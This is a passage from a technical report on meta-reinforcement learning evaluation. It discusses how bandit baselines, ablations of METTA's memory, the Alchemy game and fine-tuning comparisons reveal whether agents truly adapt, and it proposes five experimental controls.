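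On the pick-place tasks, VariBAD learned something on only 6 of 20 seeds, and those runs succeeded almost every time from the first episode. The other 14 learned nothing, so no run scored close to the 29% average. HyperX learned something on 9 of 20 seeds. The standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, as large as the difference itself, so HyperX's lead on this family could easily be due to chance.

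### Scores that only adaptation can explain

In some tests, a high enough score does prove adaptation. Suppose an agent faces two slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for every new task. This is a two-armed bandit. An agent that ignores the payouts wins half its plays on average, whichever machine it chooses. An agent that knows which machine is better wins two thirds:

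$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)]=\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac23$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two chances. If an agent reliably wins more than half its plays on new pairs of machines, it must be using the payouts it has seen. More generally, a mean score proves adaptation if it exceeds the score of the best policy that ignores its experience of the task. For the bandit, that score is exactly 50%. Nobody knows it for ML10, where a fixed policy might succeed on a held-out family that resembles a training family.

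In simple tasks like this one, researchers can also compare the agent with a Bayes-optimal agent, which adapts as well as possible. The Bayes-optimal agent starts with the true probability of each task, updates these probabilities correctly after every observation, and chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward. It tries an unfamiliar machine exactly when the information is expected to increase later reward by more than the immediate reward it gives up.

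In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on four bandit problems and ten prediction problems, with 20 time steps per task. They compared the networks with Bayes-optimal agents, using rewards for the bandit problems, because several policies can be optimal there, and predicted probabilities for the prediction problems. Over ten training runs per problem, the networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents.

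The researchers also compared the internal states of the trained network and the Bayes-optimal agent. They trained a second network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate. A likely reason is that the trained network stores more than it needs. Predicting a coin flip requires only the counts of heads and tails, so "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" should lead to the same state, but the trained network may store them differently.

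Mikulik and colleagues' results are strong evidence that meta-training can produce nearly perfect adaptation when the tasks are simple and the test tasks come from the training distribution. This evidence doesn't extend to ML10, where nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy. Mikulik and colleagues note that in complex tasks, training may not converge to the optimum, or the network may be unable to represent it.

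Falling short of the Bayes-optimal agent isn't always a flaw, either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents maximize average return regardless of risk and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. It therefore trains agents that are sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. Such an agent may adapt well and still earn a lower average return because it plays safe.

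### What METTA loses without its memory

METTA has a success rate of more than 50% on the held-out families of ML10 and ML45. Najar and colleagues tested what its two kinds of memory contribute to that rate. The first is a small network whose weights METTA updates as it acts and resets after every episode. The second is a set of summaries of finished episodes, which METTA consults later in the trial.

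| Part removed | ML10, held-out families | PointMaze | ML1 push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates within episodes | hardly any change | large drop | lower from the first episode, still behind after 25 |
| Summaries of earlier episodes | around 30% | much slower improvement during training | not tested |

METTA may still have adapted on ML10, even though the weight updates had little effect there. The summaries of earlier episodes remained enabled, and the network still received its latest reward and action at every step. The experiment shows only that adapting through weight updates added little when the agent could see the goal.

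ML1 push gives a clearer result because the agent can't see the goal. The first episode has no summaries, so METTA's higher success in that episode must come from the weight updates. Without the updates, the agent started much lower and improved as summaries accumulated, but it didn't catch up within 25 episodes. Both versions learned the training tasks well, so training scores would not have shown the difference.

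The best evidence that METTA adapts on ML10 is that removing the summaries lowered its success rate on the held-out families by at least 20 percentage points but had little effect on training performance. Najar and colleagues don't report results for a version with neither summaries nor updates, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 30% METTA would achieve without adapting.

The training curves suggest that each reduced version of the agent was trained separately. If so, the results show how well an agent can learn without a component, which may differ from how much the finished agent relies on it, because an agent trained without summaries can learn other ways to make up for their absence.

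The PointMaze experiments also measured the agents' routes, using coverage and overlap. Coverage is the share of the maze's open cells that an agent visits in an episode. Overlap is the number of cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in at least one of them. Each episode can last up to 500 steps.

| Method | Coverage | Overlap | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
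| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |

TrMRL, which applies a transformer to the steps taken so far, visited the same cells in every episode. Its episodes were long, so it was probably repeating many failed searches, which is good evidence that it wasn't using what it had experienced. But high overlap between the cells visited in different episodes isn't always bad, because an agent that has found the goal should take the same route again. Calculating overlap separately after successes and after failures would make the measure easier to interpret.

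### High scores without understanding the task

In some games, an agent can score many points without working out what is hidden. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed a game, *Alchemy*, that reveals when an agent does this. The player has three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion can change its size, colour or shape, and therefore its value, which ranges from −3 to +15 points. The player collects a stone's points by dropping it into a cauldron.

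The effects of the potions, called the chemistry, are hidden. They stay the same for ten rounds, and then the game draws a new chemistry from 167,424 possibilities. In this report's terms, each round is an episode and the ten rounds make one trial. Some rules hold in every chemistry. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who knows this can test one and infer the effect of the other.

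Wang and colleagues trained two agents with memory, using the algorithms IMPALA and V-MPO, for 20 billion steps each. They compared the agents with three hand-written players. The oracle has access to the chemistry. The ideal observer keeps track of every chemistry that fits its observations and plans the best actions within the round. The random player dips a randomly chosen stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, then cashes it in and takes another. The table gives average scores over 1,000 trials.

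| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

V-MPO's score is 54% of the oracle's, but a random player gets 51%, so the score is weak evidence that V-MPO has partly mastered the game. V-MPO closes only about 8% of the gap between the random player and the ideal observer. The ideal observer has to infer the chemistry, yet it scores just 4 points less than the oracle, which knows the chemistry in advance.

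The agent's behaviour supports the same conclusion. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first because it no longer had to experiment, while V-MPO used no fewer. V-MPO's actions had revealed enough to identify the chemistry, but it didn't use this information. Wang and colleagues also fitted two simple models to its choices, and the one that left out the opposite pairs of potions fitted better than the one that included them.

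The agent scored almost the same, 155.4, in a symbolic version of the game that replaced images with a list of features and didn't require moving around, so poor vision and clumsy movement weren't the main problem. When the agent was given the set of chemistries that were still possible, its score in the symbolic game rose sharply and its potion use fell over the trial. This shows that the agent could act on the right information but hadn't learned to extract it.

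Training can fix this. When the symbolic agent was also trained to predict facts about the game, such as how many stones of each kind were present, it scored close to the ideal observer without any extra information at test time. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports significant improvements on the symbolic game with an agent that plans ahead using a learned model.

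*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) compared tasks generated from explicit rules with control tasks that had similar statistics but no rules. People did better on the tasks with rules, while a recurrent meta-RL agent did better on those without. An agent can therefore do well on rule-based tasks by picking up statistical regularities, so a high success rate doesn't show that it learned the rules.

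### Adaptation or good pretraining?

Training on many tasks can produce a policy that does fairly well on a new task before any adaptation. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested how much meta-training adds to this. They trained an ordinary multi-task agent, then fine-tuned it on each new task by continuing training with the same algorithm. They compared this agent with PEARL, RL² and Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML) on three benchmarks with camera images or screen pixels as input.

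On CoinRun, a platform game, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then faced 20 new ones. Fine-tuning worked best. Reptile also improved on the new levels, but RL² did not. On RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, Mandi and colleagues trained agents on ten tasks and tested them on an eleventh, repeating this for five held-out tasks. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or training from scratch.

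On RLBench, PEARL performed about as well as the multi-task agent and Reptile before it had any experience of the new task, and it then failed to improve. Mandi and colleagues conclude that its success came from pretraining. They suggest that the training tasks looked so different that PEARL could recognise each one from a single image, so it never had to learn to infer the task from experience. If they are right, a more varied training set could even reduce the need to learn to adapt, as long as every task is easy to recognise.

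On Atari games, agents trained from scratch on each test game were competitive with all the pretrained ones. Without that baseline, a pretrained agent's progress on a new game could look like successful transfer.

On CoinRun, the agents could practise for 2 million steps on each new level, 400 times the 5,000 steps available on ML10, so these results don't show that fine-tuning is better when practice is limited. Fine-tuning can keep improving a policy over that many steps, while RL² has to fit everything it learns into its memory. Because fine-tuning is also a form of adaptation, the comparison tests whether agents need meta-training to adapt, not whether a given agent adapted.

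### Low scores with perfect inference

A low score also doesn't show that an agent failed to work out its task. Zintgraf and colleagues demonstrated this with a harder version of the two-direction test HalfCheetahDir, in which the runner gets no useful reward until it is more than 5 units from its starting point. The best strategy is to run far enough in one direction to find out whether it is the correct one, and turn round if it isn't.

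Some agents were given the correct belief about the task at every step, so they did not have to infer the task themselves. The correct belief gives each direction a probability of 50% until the first informative reward, and gives the correct direction a probability of 100% after that.

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
| Correct belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Correct belief, bonus for new positions | 639 |
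| Correct belief, bonus for new combinations of position and belief | 824 |
| HyperX, which infers its own belief | 820 |

Without an exploration bonus during meta-training, the agent with perfect beliefs did no better than VariBAD because it hadn't explored enough to learn how to use those beliefs. With a bonus only for new positions, some agents ran in the wrong direction, found that it was wrong, and returned to the unrewarded zone, but hadn't learned to continue to the other side.

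Poor motor skill can have the same effect. A robot arm may work out that an object belongs on a shelf and still drop it every time. The adaptation budget can also be too short, as it would be for PEARL on the grid where it needs about six episodes to find the hidden goal. An agent may also adapt correctly but search inefficiently. In another experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues, an agent had to find treasure hidden along a circle. VariBAD learned to walk round the circle until it reached the treasure, while HyperX learned to climb a hill first to see where the treasure was, then go straight to it.

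Researchers could look for hidden inference by reading the goal's position from the agent's memory, but this would show only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit problems, even untrained networks had internal states that matched those of the Bayes-optimal agents fairly well, probably because a large random network stores a trace of all its inputs. Giving the agent the answer, as in Alchemy, is a better test of what it lacks.

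### Five controls

A claim of adaptation is much stronger if it survives these comparisons:

| Control | Result that supports adaptation | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reset before scoring | the score falls | the agent would have done as well without practice |
| Experience from the wrong task | the score is lower than with the right experience | any experience would have helped |
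| Non-adaptive multi-task policy | it scores lower than the agent | training had already produced a fixed policy that is good enough |
| Training from scratch with the same practice | it scores lower than the agent | the new task is easy to learn within the budget |
| Oracle that knows the task | it scores higher than the unadapted agent | knowing the task makes no difference to success |

Resetting the agent's memory between episodes is a fair test because it only returns the memory to its state at the start of every trial. Resetting it at every step would also remove adaptation within an episode, but the agent might then fail simply because it never trained that way.

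*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) applies a similar control to language-model agents that can store experience in a text memory and in extra trained weights. In one comparison on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, the complete agent succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% with only the trained weights and 23.6% with only the memory. The agents had already seen these tasks, so the results may reflect memorised solutions. On AppWorld, another set of tasks, agents with only the trained weights did worse than agents that had never adapted. A drop after removing a component can therefore mean that the remaining parts work poorly alone, so the size of the drop may not measure the component's contribution.

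Giving the agent experience from the wrong task tests whether its improvement depends on which task it practised, which a reset can't test. An agent might improve only because its memory has been running for a while, or because it always explores in early episodes and explores less later. Either could happen whichever task it had practised. Anyone who followed the misleading pseudocode in Meta-World's evaluation guide would run this control unintentionally.

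Testing the agent after it practises a wrong task from the same family can also show what it learned. Suppose its success rate is 10% after a reset, 35% after practising another position in the same family, and 60% after practising the right position. Then roughly 25 percentage points come from learning about the family and another 25 from learning the position. The reset score is needed for comparison because misleading experience can push an agent below its starting level.

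These two controls require no further meta-training because they use the same trained agent. A standard ML10 test takes 2,600 episodes per run, including practice. If the experimenter saves the agent's adapted state after each practice phase, both controls can reuse the saved states, and each adds only 600 scored episodes. Together they make the test about 46% longer.

The multi-task policy needs its own training run, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps, but it should receive only the current observation. Its score estimates what a fixed policy can achieve, and poor training would make that estimate too low. A comparison with training from scratch tests the value of earlier training more than adaptation, since an agent can beat that baseline with a good fixed policy. Training from scratch is also a weak baseline on ML10, which allows so little practice.

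The oracle is easy to build when only the goal's position is hidden, since researchers can train a version of the agent that sees that position. A task label wouldn't help on a new task family, because the agent never learned what the label means. The closest substitute is an agent trained on that family, such as the PPO agents that reach about 90% on most Meta-World families. That agent has also practised the movements far more, so a meta-RL agent that scores lower may have recognised the task correctly but lack the skill to carry it out.
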